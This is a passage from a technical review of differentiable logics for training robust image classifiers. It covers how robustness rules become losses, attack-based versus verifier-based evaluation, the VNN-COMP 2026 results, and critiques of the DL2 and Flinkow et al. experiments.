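where c and i each range over all m classes, ŷ_c is the label entry for class c, y_i is the network's logit zᵢ, and a ⊸ b is the QLL implication b − a. Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026), in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, score a label entry as minus its logarithm. The true class has a label entry of 1 and scores 0. Every other class has a label entry of 0 and scores +∞.

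For a wrong class c, the outer implication subtracts infinity and gives −∞. Since exp(−∞) is 0, that class drops out of the outer "and". Only the term for the true class t remains, and inside it each implication scores zᵢ − zₜ. The constraint loss is therefore

C = (1/p) · ln Σᵢ exp(p(zᵢ − zₜ))

With p = 1, this becomes

C = ln Σᵢ exp(zᵢ) − zₜ = −ln( exp(zₜ) / Σᵢ exp(zᵢ) ) = −ln pₜ

where pₜ is the softmax probability of the true class. That is ordinary cross-entropy. For any other p, C is the cross-entropy of the logits after multiplying them all by p, divided by p.

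In the example, logits of 2.0, 2.5 and 1.0 give the true class a probability of 0.33, and −ln 0.33 is about 1.10. The QLL formula gives the same value, since ln(1 + exp(0.5) + exp(−1.0)) is also about 1.10. The 1 comes from comparing the true class with itself, and leaving it out gives the earlier value of 0.70.

That 1 also keeps the loss from falling below zero and makes the gradient shrink as the true logit rises. The slope in the true logit is now −(1 − pₜ), which is −0.67 at a logit of 2.0 and −0.43 at 3.0, instead of −1 at both. The gradient shrinks faster for larger p. With p = 5, the slope goes from −0.92 to −0.08 over the same change. As p grows without limit, C approaches the amount by which the largest other logit exceeds the true logit, or 0 if none does. In that limit, QLL has the same flat region as DL2.

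Training for classification robustness in QLL at p = 1 therefore minimises

cross-entropy on the clean image + λ · cross-entropy on the worst perturbed image PGD can find

This is adversarial training with an additional clean term, which Goodfellow and colleagues had also included. The remaining differences are the rule for setting λ and, in the main 2026 results, the use of p = 5 instead of 1. If QLL beats the other logics on this rule, it may be partly because QLL is the closest to a method already known to work. We can't tell from the 2026 study, because its baseline network was trained with neither a logic nor adversarial training.

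Flinkow and colleagues used a slightly different rule for STL. Its formula returns 0 whenever the smallest score is 0, and comparing the true class with itself always gives a score of 0. Including that comparison would have made the STL loss flat for correctly classified images, so they left it out.

The identity doesn't hold for the other rules. For a coat, the clothing rule at p = 1 becomes ln Σ exp(zᵢ) − z_coat, where the sum covers only the three kinds of footwear. Because the sum has no term for the coat, the expression has no lower limit. It also ignores shirts and pullovers.

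### Which logic should train best?

The 2026 paper lists three features that should help: a shadow-lifting "and", connectives that approach the true minimum and maximum, and gradients that stay nonzero once the rule holds. STL and QLL have all three, and QLL's gradients are closer to those of the true maximum. DL2 is shadow-lifting, but its gradient is zero once the rule holds. Among the fuzzy logics, only product logic is shadow-lifting. By these criteria, QLL ranks first, followed by STL and then DL2, and product logic ranks ahead of the other fuzzy logics.

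Other theoretical criteria give different rankings. The 2024 study rated the product a poor "and" for learning, because if both conditions have a truth of 0.1, the slope in each is only 0.1. It rated Yager's "and" as suitable, although it is not shadow-lifting. The study also measured how well fuzzy logics preserve statements that are true by logic alone, by averaging their truth over all possible inputs. "A or not A" averages 1 in Łukasiewicz logic but 0.75 in Gödel logic. Across 22 such statements, Łukasiewicz logic scored highest, at 0.93, and Gödel logic lowest, at 0.60. The test does not work for DL2, which lacks a general "not". Its results also depend on the statements chosen.

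The original evidence for shadow-lifting is also thin. Varnai and Dimarogonas simulated one robot task, with 25 runs per setting. Runs using their measure reached the goal 20–25% sooner than runs using the plain minimum. But when the robot had no guidance towards the goal, only 60% of runs with the new measure produced a workable solution, compared with 84% with the plain minimum.

Some rules, such as strong classification robustness, consist of a single comparison, so they can't be used to compare the logics' connectives. STL and QLL have the same loss for this rule, δ − zₜ, and any advantage they have over DL2 on it must come from how they translate the comparison. For rules that contain "and", the logics differ in several ways, and Flinkow and colleagues concede that they can't separate the effect of the scale from that of the connectives. In their results, Gödel, Yager and product logic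 performed similarly, even though Gödel uses the exact minimum, Yager approximates it and product does neither.

### From a low loss to a guarantee

Fischer and colleagues proved that the DL2 loss is exactly 0 if and only if the rule holds. Capucci and colleagues object that we learn little from this because the loss is never exactly 0 in practice. The loss can reach 0 for a single image, as it did in the example, but the objection is fair for the training objective, which averages over thousands of images. The theorem doesn't establish any benefit from reducing a loss from 0.5 to 0.1.

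They define the degree to which an output satisfies a rule as exp(−C) for every value of C, and prove that this equals the degree to which one can derive the rule within QLL from the network's output. For classification robustness at p = 1, exp(−C) is pₜ, the probability of the true class.

For a single image, the loss can also be low or high enough to determine whether the prediction is correct. If C is below (ln 2)/p, the rivals' terms in the sum add up to less than 1, so each rival is below the true class and the prediction is correct. If C is above (ln m)/p, at least one rival is above the true class and the prediction is wrong. Between these values, the loss doesn't determine which is the case. With ten classes, that range is 0.69 to 2.30 at p = 1 and 0.14 to 0.46 at p = 5.

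These results all concern one fixed input x′. Capucci and colleagues leave the quantifier over the ball outside the logic in their theorem, and say the next step is to include it. Flinkow and colleagues say they have not proved a bound linking the constraint loss at test time to satisfaction of the original rule. With p = 1, if PGD ends at a point where C is 0.3, the label is correct there, but another point in the same ball may have a loss of 3.

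## What an attack measures and what a proof measures

A low loss at the point where PGD stops does not show that a rule holds in the rest of the ball. Researchers can check how often it holds there by sampling the ball at random, attacking it, or running a verifier, a program that tries to prove the rule for every point at once. These methods can give very different results. On the MNIST networks that Flinkow and colleagues trained with Gödel logic, the attack nearly always failed, the verifier proved nothing, and 95.3% of random perturbations left the label correct.

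### Three scores for one rule

Casadio and colleagues defined a separate measure for each method. Let P(x′) mean that the rule holds at the perturbed image x′, let A(x) be the point that an attack returns for the image x, and let N be the number of test images.

- Constraint accuracy = (1/N) · Σ over x of [ share of n random points x′ in B(x, ε) with P(x′) true ]
- Constraint security = (1/N) · [ number of images x with P(A(x)) true ]
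- Verified constraint satisfaction = (1/N) · [ number of images x for which a verifier proves P(x′) for every x′ in B(x, ε) ]

Constraint accuracy estimates how often an ordinary user would run into a violation, and constraint security estimates how hard it would be for an attacker to produce one. Verified satisfaction concerns whether any violation exists. The names vary between papers. Fischer and colleagues, who introduced DL2, used "constraint accuracy" for what Casadio and colleagues call constraint security.

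Random sampling is the weakest test. If the rule fails in one ten-thousandth of the volume of every ball, constraint accuracy is 99.99%, even though the rule doesn't hold throughout the ball for any image. Casadio and colleagues measured 100% for standard robustness and over 98% for strong classification robustness, and decided that the measure wasn't worth discussing in detail. On MNIST at ε = 0.2, a normally trained network in the 2026 study kept the right label on 94.0% of random perturbations, but the attack succeeded on every image.

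If a verifier correctly proves a rule for an image, no sample or attack can violate it within the region the proof covers. Verified satisfaction therefore can't exceed satisfaction under sampling or attack when all three are measured on the same images. Published scores often come from different images because proofs are slow. Flinkow and colleagues verified a random subset of the test set, and Casadio and colleagues verified 200 images. With 200 images, a verified share near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points.

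### Robust accuracy also requires the right label

Empirical and certified robust accuracy count only images that the network classifies correctly. This requirement makes no difference for classification robustness, because the rule refers to the true label, so a misclassified image breaks it even without a perturbation. Verified satisfaction therefore equals certified robust accuracy, and constraint security equals empirical robust accuracy, provided that the evaluator also checks the clean image.

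A network's scores for standard robustness and classification robustness can differ widely. Casadio and colleagues trained one Fashion-MNIST network for which the verifier proved standard robustness on all 200 images but classification robustness on only 34% of them.

Flinkow and colleagues rank their networks by constraint score multiplied by clean accuracy, but this product doesn't reliably give the share of images that are classified correctly and also satisfy the constraint. If a network classifies 90% of images correctly and provably satisfies standard robustness on 50%, then between 40% and 50% of images have both properties. The product, 45%, is right only if the two are independent. For classification robustness, the product counts the correct label twice, because the constraint already requires it.

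### Bounds from below and above

For a given network, rule and budget, true robust accuracy is a fixed number that nobody can usually compute. Every image with a valid proof is robust, and every robust image survives every attack, so

certified robust accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy

In a hypothetical test, a network classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly, and an attack changes the label of 300 of those 900. Empirical robust accuracy is 600/1,000, or 60%, and the attack success rate is 300/900, or 33%. A verifier run on the same 900 images proves robustness for 450, finds counterexamples for 350 and runs out of time on 100. Certified robust accuracy is 450/1,000, or 45%. The 100 undecided images may or may not be robust, so true robust accuracy is between 45% and 55%, and the attack missed between 50 and 150 vulnerable images.

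The attack can still narrow that range, because some of its 300 successes may be among the timeouts. None can be among the 450 proved images. If 20 of the timeouts are attack successes, only 80 images remain undecided and the upper limit drops to 53%.

Timeouts can make it impossible to tell which of two networks is more robust. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports results for two CIFAR-10 networks, both trained to make proofs easier, at ε = 2/255. The verifier had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 images. It certified 66.04% of the images for the standard network and timed out on 6.58%. For a wider version, it certified 60.28% and timed out on 14.33%. True robust accuracy is therefore between 66.0% and 72.6% for the standard network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wider one. Because these ranges overlap,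 the wider network may be more robust despite its lower certified accuracy.

### How an attack can fail on a fragile network

Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by 100 multiplies every logit by 100. This does not change the order of the classes for any input, so true robust accuracy stays the same. But if the correct class's logit was 2 above the next highest, it is now 200 above, and the next class's probability falls to about exp(−200), which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The cross-entropy loss and its gradient are then exactly zero, so PGD stays where it started and the network appears robust.

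Researchers call this kind of effect gradient masking. The gradients no longer help an attack find adversarial examples, but the examples still exist. According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), Athalye and colleagues showed that masking had made many weak defences look strong. Masking can also arise by accident. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, reports that Li and colleagues found it in networks trained with TRADES, a well-established robust training method, under some choices of batch size, learning rate and loss weight.

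Even when gradients exist, they can mislead PGD. It follows the slope at its current position, which may lead to a small local peak while the violation lies elsewhere. Restarting from other random points helps, but how much depends on how rare the good starting points are. If one start in 20 leads to a violation, a single run has a 5% chance of finding it, 20 runs have a 64% chance and 100 runs have a 99.4% chance. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark whose designers used 1,000 restarts of 100 steps each to remove images with adversarial examples. The 2026 MNIST experiments used two restarts of 20 steps.

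The result of an attack also depends on its step size. With ε = 0.3, 40 steps of 0.001 can move a pixel by at most 0.04, so the attack never gets near the boundary of the cube of allowed perturbations. Steps of 0.6 push every pixel to one of its two limits, so the attack tries only the cube's corners.

Finally, the attack may maximise the wrong loss. When Flinkow and colleagues attacked their Gödel-trained networks with the QLL loss instead of the Gödel loss, the share of images that survived fell from 94.7% to 0.3%. The Gödel loss is flat wherever the rule holds, so it gives the attack no gradient to follow there. There was other reason to suspect that the Gödel attack was weak, because it had lowered accuracy by less than three points from the 97.5% on clean images, and random noise had lowered it nearly as much.

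No single loss always gives the strongest attack. On dice networks trained with STL, 41.8% of images survived an attack that used the STL loss, and 44.7% survived one that used the QLL loss. The safest score comes from running several attacks and counting an image as surviving only if all of them fail.

### AutoAttack and current advice

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, built that principle into a standard test, AutoAttack. Its core is AutoPGD, which the 2026 study also used. AutoPGD starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole ball, and adds momentum, so that each step partly continues the previous one. At set points in the run, it checks how often recent steps raised the loss and whether the best loss so far has improved. If progress has stalled, it halves the step size and resumes from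 the best point found so far.

AutoAttack runs four attacks:

1. AutoPGD on the cross-entropy loss.
2. AutoPGD on a loss called the difference of logits ratio, aimed at one wrong class at a time.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
4. Square Attack, which changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help. It needs only the network's output scores, so flat gradients don't stop it.

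In its basic form, the difference of logits ratio is

−(zₜ − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

Multiplying all logits by 100 scales the numerator and denominator equally, so the ratio doesn't change and the rescaling trick no longer works. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 defended models. *Auto-ART* reports that in all but one case they measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had, often by more than 10 percentage points.

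AutoAttack remains a popular benchmark in 2026. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) presents it as a response to a 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues, which advised researchers to design attacks for the specific defence, use several different kinds, and verify that they have converged. AutoAttack provides the variety and the convergence checks without requiring the user to choose settings. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn that evaluations of attacks are often unreliable because researchers compare attacks on different models, use unchecked code, and give some attacks more computation than others. Their AttackBench project runs attacks under equal conditions and ranks the implementations by how close they come to the best achievable result.

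Running an attack on MNIST with a budget of 0.5 is a way to check the attack without new software. That budget is enough to turn every image grey, so an attack that leaves accuracy well above 10% isn't working.

AutoAttack searches for inputs that change the predicted label, so it doesn't directly test standard robustness or the clothing rule. To test those, researchers have to supply their own loss, as Flinkow and colleagues did with AutoPGD. Unless they also adapt AutoAttack's other three attacks, they can't use them to catch violations that AutoPGD misses.

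### How a verifier works

A verifier searches for a counterexample to a rule and tries to prove that none exists. For classification robustness, a counterexample is a point x′ in the ball where some other class scores at least as high as the true class. If no such point exists, the rule holds.

A small example shows the main methods. Suppose an attacker can shift one input value by s, measured in units of ε, so that s runs from −1 to 1. The true class leads its only rival by

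m(s) = 0.6 + ReLU(2s) − ReLU(s + 0.5)

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The lead is smallest at s = 0, where it is 0.1, so the label never changes. The verifier has to establish this without trying every s.

*Interval bounds* track only the lowest and highest value of each unit. Here ReLU(2s) is between 0 and 2, and ReLU(s + 0.5) is between 0 and 1.5. The lead is therefore at least 0.6 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.9, which is too low to prove that the lead stays positive. The bound is loose because it combines values that can't occur together. ReLU(2s) is 0 only if s is at most 0, while ReLU(s + 0.5) reaches 1.5 only at s = 1.

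*Linear relaxation* keeps track of s by enclosing each ReLU between straight lines. On this range, ReLU(s + 0.5) is never above 0.75(s + 1), the line joining its two endpoints. ReLU(2s) is never below 2αs, for any α from 0 to 1. Together these give

m(s) ≥ −0.15 + (2α − 0.75)s

With α = 0, the worst case is again −0.9. With α = 0.375, the s term disappears and the bound improves to −0.15. The verifier α,β-CROWN tunes such slopes by gradient ascent, but in this example even the best slope leaves the bound below zero.

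*Branch and bound* splits the problem where the relaxation is loose. If s is at most −0.5, both ReLUs are 0 and the lead is 0.6. If s is at least −0.5, then ReLU(s + 0.5) is s + 0.5, and the lead is 0.1 + ReLU(2s) − s. Using α = 0.5 for the remaining ReLU gives a lower bound of 0.1 on the lead. The lead is positive in both cases, which completes the proof.

A verifier doesn't need to split a ReLU that is always on or always off within the ball. With k uncertain ReLUs there can be 2ᵏ cases, although good bounds settle many of them together. A larger ε makes more ReLUs uncertain, and changing the weights can do the same even if the network still computes the same function. Ladner and colleagues describe a tool named Relusplitter that rewrites a network into an equivalent one that is harder to verify. A missing proof can therefore result from the particular weights that training produced, even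 when the network's predictions are robust.

*Solver-based search* starts from equations. Marabou, the verifier used in both the Casadio and Flinkow studies, writes each weighted sum as a linear equation and each ReLU as a separate condition. It looks for values that satisfy the equations and the negated rule, then repairs any ReLU condition that these values break. When repairs keep failing, it considers the ReLU's on and off cases separately. If every case ends in a contradiction, the rule holds. NeuralSAT, another verifier, also records which combinations of on and off cases have failed so it can skip them later.

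### Complete and incomplete methods

A verifier is sound if everything it claims to prove is true, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. Albarghouthi calls the complete methods built on solvers "constraint-based" and calls methods that push a whole set of inputs through the network, as intervals do, "abstraction-based". Interval bounds and linear relaxation are sound but incomplete, and they would fail on the example above however long they ran. Adding branch and bound makes them complete for ReLU networks.

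A complete verifier may still take a long time to run. Casadio and colleagues note that the verification problem is NP-complete, and no known algorithm solves every such problem in polynomial time. They reduced their hidden layer from 100 units to 30 before using Marabou. Flinkow and colleagues also chose small networks, but verification still took almost nine days of computation, while training took less than four.

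### Softmax and rules about two runs

Linear equations and ReLUs can't express softmax exactly, because it contains exponentials and a division. Leaving it out is harmless for classification robustness, but a threshold on a probability is harder to handle. With m classes, the true class is sure to have a probability of at least η if its logit leads every other logit by at least

ln( (m − 1) · η / (1 − η) )

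For ten classes and η = 0.52, the required lead is about 2.28, which a solver for linear conditions can check. The condition is stricter than necessary, so some networks that meet the probability threshold will fail it. Several newer tools, including α,β-CROWN and PyRAT, can bound softmax directly, and the competition includes small vision transformers that use softmax internally.

Rules that compare outputs raise another difficulty. Standard robustness and Lipschitz robustness around a test image each need only one run of the network, because f(x) on the fixed clean image is a list of known numbers. But in Lipschitz robustness the permitted output change depends on how far the input has moved, and the competition's original rule format, VNN-LIB 1.0, couldn't relate inputs to outputs in this way. Kaulen and colleagues describe a workaround from another benchmark, whose designers added connections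 that copy the inputs into the outputs.

If both images can vary, the verifier has to reason about two copies of the network. Checking monotonicity, the requirement that a larger input never produce a smaller output, is one such case. If the verifier bounds each copy separately and finds that each output is between 0 and 2, it can conclude only that their difference is between −2 and 2, even when the two inputs are almost equal. PyRAT avoids this by tracking relations between the copies. VNN-LIB 2.0, which the competition adopted in 2026, can express rules that involve two copies.

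### The 2026 verification competition

VNN-COMP compares verifiers each year on hardware of equal cost. A tool gets 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample, gets nothing for a timeout, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. The main track in 2026 had 3,373 individual problems across 24 benchmarks, so the highest possible score was 2,400.

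| Tool | Score | Counterexamples found | Rules proved | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,182 | 1,982 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,161 | 1,947 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,093 | 1,586 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 998 | 1,639 | 94 |
| SuperSimple (9th) | 665.3 | 1,007 | 544 | 14 |

α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. Vibecheck was new in 2026. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. All of the top four combine some form of bounding with case splitting.

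SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, runs PGD and then linear relaxation, without branch and bound. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. On these problems, a simple attack could show that a rule fails nearly as often as the best tool, but proving that a rule holds usually took branch and bound.

α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the problems, but this doesn't mean that it could settle 94% of ordinary test images. Some benchmark designers remove images that simple methods can verify, and many of the networks are small or come from training that makes proofs easier. Marabou didn't compete in 2025 or 2026, so its standing against these tools is unclear. Some of the images on which it timed out in the studies of logical constraints might be within reach of a current winner.

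The errors matter because certified accuracy is a lower bound only if the proofs are right. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, and the organisers did so for every one submitted. A claimed proof is harder to check, so the SoundnessBench benchmark includes problems with hidden counterexamples that PGD has difficulty finding, to expose false proofs. Many verifiers also reason about exact real numbers, while a deployed network rounds at every step, so the two can disagree when scores are almost tied. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is to make tools submit proofs that others can check.

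### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a different kind of certificate, and it works for networks too large for the methods above. Starting from a classifier f, one defines a new classifier g. To classify an image, g adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ many times, runs f on each noisy copy and returns the most common label. If f gives the winning label with probability at least p, where p is above one half, then the label of g can't change within a Euclidean distance of

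R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.32.

The exact value of p is unknown, so one estimates a lower bound from the noisy samples, and the certificate holds only with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%. The certificate also applies only to g. The original classifier f may still have an adversarial example right next to the image, so a smoothing certificate can't substitute for certified robust accuracy of f.

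Converting a Euclidean guarantee to the max norm also weakens it greatly. The corners of a max-norm ball of size ε around an MNIST image lie at a Euclidean distance of ε · √784, or 28ε, from the image. A guarantee within a Euclidean radius of 0.32 therefore covers a max-norm budget of only about 0.011, compared with the budgets of 0.1 to 0.3 common in studies of logical constraints on MNIST.

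## Experiments that train for robustness and test with attacks

Attacks take far less computation than proofs, and several studies of robustness constraints test their networks only with attacks. Their results look similar, in that normally trained networks violate the constraint on almost every attacked image, while networks trained with a differentiable logic satisfy it on most of them. But the size of the improvement depends on more than the logic, and in one case the reported score can't be measuring correct, robust predictions.

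### The DL2 experiments of 2019

Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*, trained classifiers on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. For the two greyscale datasets they used a network with six convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, and two ordinary ones. For CIFAR-10 they used ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network. They compared training on cross-entropy alone with training on cross-entropy plus the DL2 loss, for four rules about stability:

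- *Threshold, searched.* The log-probability of the true class stays above a threshold for every valid image within a max-norm budget of 0.3. This is a form of strong classification robustness.
- *Lipschitz, searched.* Take any two images and any point within 0.3 of each. The logits at the two points differ by at most L times the distance between the points.
- *Close pairs.* If two images in the dataset are close in Euclidean distance, their output probabilities are similar.
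- *Lipschitz pairs.* The Lipschitz condition holds between images in the dataset, with no perturbation.

PGD searches for violations of two of the rules, so their scores measure constraint security. The scores for the other two rules come from unperturbed images.

| Rule | Dataset | Accuracy (%), without → with DL2 | Rule satisfied (%), without → with DL2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, searched | MNIST | 99.56 → 99.60 | 0.00 → 99.96 |
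| | Fashion-MNIST | 92.56 → 92.93 | 0.00 → 99.91 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 92.18 → 92.18 | 0.00 → 99.95 |
| Lipschitz, searched | MNIST | 99.62 → 99.56 | 0.00 → 100.00 |
| | Fashion-MNIST | 92.79 → 81.10 | 0.00 → 98.64 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 92.11 → 92.05 | 0.00 → 99.55 |
| Close pairs | MNIST | 99.57 → 98.26 | 97.90 → 99.41 |
| | Fashion-MNIST | 92.33 → 88.13 | 94.50 → 98.36 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 92.11 → 89.46 | 91.39 → 95.46 |
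| Lipschitz pairs | MNIST | 99.54 → 97.90 | 9.65 → 99.90 |
| | Fashion-MNIST | 92.66 → 89.08 | 5.62 → 99.78 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 91.39 → 90.57 | 5.00 → 99.41 |

A fifth rule, that the output at a point between two images should lie roughly between their outputs, was harder to learn. DL2 raised the score for this rule only from 17.58% to 42.19% on MNIST and from 21.24% to 53.16% on Fashion-MNIST.

The scores reported for the searched threshold rule appear inconsistent with the reported accuracies. On CIFAR-10, the score rose from 0% to 99.95% with no loss of accuracy, at a budget about ten times the one Mądry and colleagues used on that dataset. Fischer and colleagues list a threshold of 0.52, which presumably applies to the probability itself, since a log-probability is never positive. If so, every misclassified clean image already breaks the rule, because its true class has at most half of the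 probability. The score therefore can't exceed the accuracy, but it is 7.77 points above the CIFAR-10 accuracy of 92.18%. On Fashion-MNIST, the excess is 6.98 points.

PGD may have missed violations at the centre of the ball, or the experiment may have applied the threshold to the raw logit, as the same paper does in a worked example. A network can pass a logit threshold by raising all its logits together, which would explain a near-perfect score alongside an ordinary error rate. In either case, the result doesn't show that 99.95% of images kept the right label.

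The close-pairs rule reduced accuracy more than the searched threshold rule did, although it involves no attack. It ignores labels, so it can conflict with them. On MNIST, it applies to pairs of images within a Euclidean distance of 7.8 and limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between their outputs to 2.9. If a 4 and a 9 are that close and the network is nearly certain about the 4, then to satisfy the rule it must give the 9 a probability of at least e^(−2.9), or about 5.5%, of being a 4. The threshold rule always favours the true class, as cross-entropy does.

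Fischer and colleagues attributed the losses of accuracy to a conflict between robustness and accuracy that Tsipras and colleagues described in 2018. That conflict doesn't explain why the searched Lipschitz rule lowered accuracy by 11.69 points on Fashion-MNIST and by 0.06 on the other two datasets. The loss was larger on Fashion-MNIST than on MNIST even though the limit L was looser, at 0.3 compared with 0.1.

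### A different search for violations

Fischer and colleagues searched for the point that minimises the loss of the *negated* rule, whereas Flinkow and colleagues later maximised the loss of the rule itself. The two searches therefore have gradients in opposite places.

With a probability threshold of 0.52, the negated threshold rule has the DL2 loss max(ln pₜ − ln 0.52, 0). At a point where pₜ is 0.9, this loss is about 0.55 and has a nonzero gradient, so PGD can move towards a violation even though the rule holds there. Once pₜ falls below 0.52, the loss is zero and the search stops. If it stops at 0.50, the training loss there is ln(0.52/0.50), or about 0.04. Another point in the ball might have a pₜ of 0.01 and a training loss of 3.95, but PGD won't find it because the search has already stopped.

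Maximising the rule's own DL2 loss has the reverse effect. This loss is flat while the rule holds, so the search has no direction to follow, but once it finds a violation it keeps making it worse. The flat region that weakens DL2 in the later experiments therefore comes partly from how those experiments used the logic.

The search also slowed training. For the threshold rule on MNIST, with 50 PGD steps per image, an epoch (one pass through the training images) took 866 seconds instead of 14. At that rate, 200 epochs take 48 hours instead of 47 minutes. On CIFAR-10, where the search used only 7 steps, training took about ten times as long.

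### The 2023 preview

In *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023), Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan dropped the search and applied rules only to images already in the training set. They noted that DL2's close-pairs rule left little to improve, because the normally trained Fashion-MNIST network already satisfied it 94.50% of the time. They left out the Lipschitz rule because it contains neither "and" nor "if … then", the connectives they wanted to compare. Their own rules were about which classes resemble each other.

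To make background knowledge more useful, they trained on only part of each dataset and gave 10% of the images wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, the normally trained network satisfied the rule on 48.65% of test images. DL2 raised this to 52.21%, and the best fuzzy implication raised it to 90.74%, with accuracy less than a percentage point below the original 79.06%. In their next paper, they judged that the constraints had not had a major impact on learning. That fairly describes the DL2 result but understates the fuzzy one. Nobody attacked these networks, so the scores are not evidence about robustness.

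The preview tried a range of weights for the constraint loss with each logic and found that a poorly chosen weight could make a logic that ought to do badly beat one that ought to do well. This problem affects the later comparisons.

### The 2024 comparison

In their 2024 study, revised in March 2025, Flinkow and colleagues added an AutoPGD search and replaced the hand-picked weights with GradNorm. The search used 20 to 40 steps and 3 to 70 random restarts, depending on the experiment, and they doubled the number of steps for testing. They trained simple convolutional networks for 50 epochs, in large batches of 1,024 to 4,096 images to keep the computation manageable with such a strong search. To guard against overfitting, they applied random rotations, crops and similar changes to the training images. The baseline had no constraint loss.

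They trained for standard robustness, which requires every output probability to stay within δ of its value on the clean image. They did not use classification robustness because its usual definition selects the highest-scoring class, and that operation has no useful gradient. Flinkow and colleagues avoided this problem in 2026 by writing the rule as a set of comparisons.

Standard robustness needs only one comparison, so all the fuzzy logics translate it into the same loss and share one row in the results. The MNIST budget of 0.4 is severe because a black background pixel can rise to 0.4 and a white ink pixel can fall to 0.6, which leaves a fifth of the original contrast.

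Flinkow and colleagues ran a similar MNIST experiment for *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* in 2025, with a smaller budget and a tighter limit on the output. They trained for 100 epochs and again used AutoPGD (20 steps and 30 restarts) and GradNorm. The table includes both studies.

| Experiment | Measure (%) | Baseline | DL2 | Fuzzy logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2024 (ε = 0.4, δ = 0.1) | Accuracy | 99.17 | 92.97 | 91.02 |
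| | Constraint accuracy | 79.41 | 99.44 | 100.00 |
| | Constraint security | 0.02 | 80.82 | 93.47 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 2024 (ε = 0.2, δ = 0.1) | Accuracy | 89.79 | 79.22 | 75.23 |
| | Constraint accuracy | 55.81 | 99.66 | 99.55 |
| | Constraint security | 0.02 | 58.14 | 86.89 |
| MNIST, 2025 (ε = 0.3, δ = 0.05) | Accuracy | 99.30 | 96.96 | 86.27 |
| | Constraint accuracy | 85.64 | 98.08 | 99.15 |
| | Constraint security | 0.49 | 92.38 | 92.18 |

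Each network's figures come from the best of its last few epochs, as judged by these same test scores. The baselines again did much better under random perturbations than under attack, keeping the rule on 56% to 86% of random perturbations but on less than 0.5% of attacked images.

### The price in accuracy

In all three experiments, training for the rule made the classifier worse at its main task. On MNIST in 2024, accuracy fell by 6.20 percentage points with DL2 and 8.15 with fuzzy logic. The error rate rose from 0.83% to 7.03% with DL2 and 8.98% with fuzzy logic, about 8.5 and 11 times the baseline. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy fell by 10.57 and 14.56 points, which roughly doubled an error rate that was already about 10%. Many clothes in that dataset differ only in shades of grey, and a perturbation within the budget of 0.2 can erase some of those differences, which may partly explain the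 larger drops.

In the 2024 results, fuzzy logic had 12.65 points higher constraint security than DL2 on MNIST, but 1.95 points lower accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, its constraint security was 28.75 points higher and its accuracy 3.99 points lower. Whether the added security justifies the lost accuracy depends on the application. In the 2025 results, the two logics had almost the same constraint security, but fuzzy logic lost 13.03 points of accuracy while DL2 lost 2.34.

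The losses themselves suggest one reason why fuzzy logic scored higher in 2024. Let d be the largest change in any output probability. For d above δ, the DL2 loss is d − δ, which has a slope of 1. The fuzzy loss is (d − δ)/(d + δ), and its slope is

2δ / (d + δ)²

With δ = 0.1, the slope is 5 just above the limit and 0.17 at d = 1. Fuzzy logic therefore has the most influence on images whose outputs have moved slightly too far, and very little on those whose outputs have moved from one extreme to the other. Constraint security measures how many images pass, and near misses are the easiest to turn into passes. But nobody has tested this explanation, and it doesn't account for the tie in 2025, when the smaller δ made the slopes differ even more.

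The loss weights are another possible cause of the reversal between 2024 and 2025. GradNorm adjusts them during training, so the DL2 network and the fuzzy network may have ended up with different balances between accuracy and stability. Each experiment trained only one network per logic, so the reversal could also come from the budget, δ, the length of training or chance. A fairer comparison would train each logic at several balances and plot accuracy against constraint security. If one logic's curve lay above the other's throughout, that logic would be better.

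The 2025 paper also tests robustness outside image classification, using a small network that steers a gliding drone. The network moves the drone's centre of mass to a position between 0.181 and 0.193, and a Lipschitz rule limits how sharply that position may change with the sensor readings. Constraint security rose from 0% to 71.88% with DL2 and 93.75% with fuzzy logic. The network's typical error also grew, from 3% of the output range to 15% with DL2 and 18% with fuzzy logic. As in 2024, fuzzy logic was more stable but less accurate than DL2.

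### The missing control

The baseline networks were never trained on worst-case perturbations. A network trained with DL2 has an additional loss term, and it also trains on the images, found with PGD, that violate the rule most. The experiments change both at once, so we can't tell from them how much each contributes.

For standard robustness, the logic adds very little. The DL2 loss is the output change minus δ, or zero if that is negative, and one could define it without any logic. Two suitable controls would be ordinary adversarial training and a version that runs the same search but penalises the output change directly, with no threshold. The 2024 and 2025 experiments included neither.

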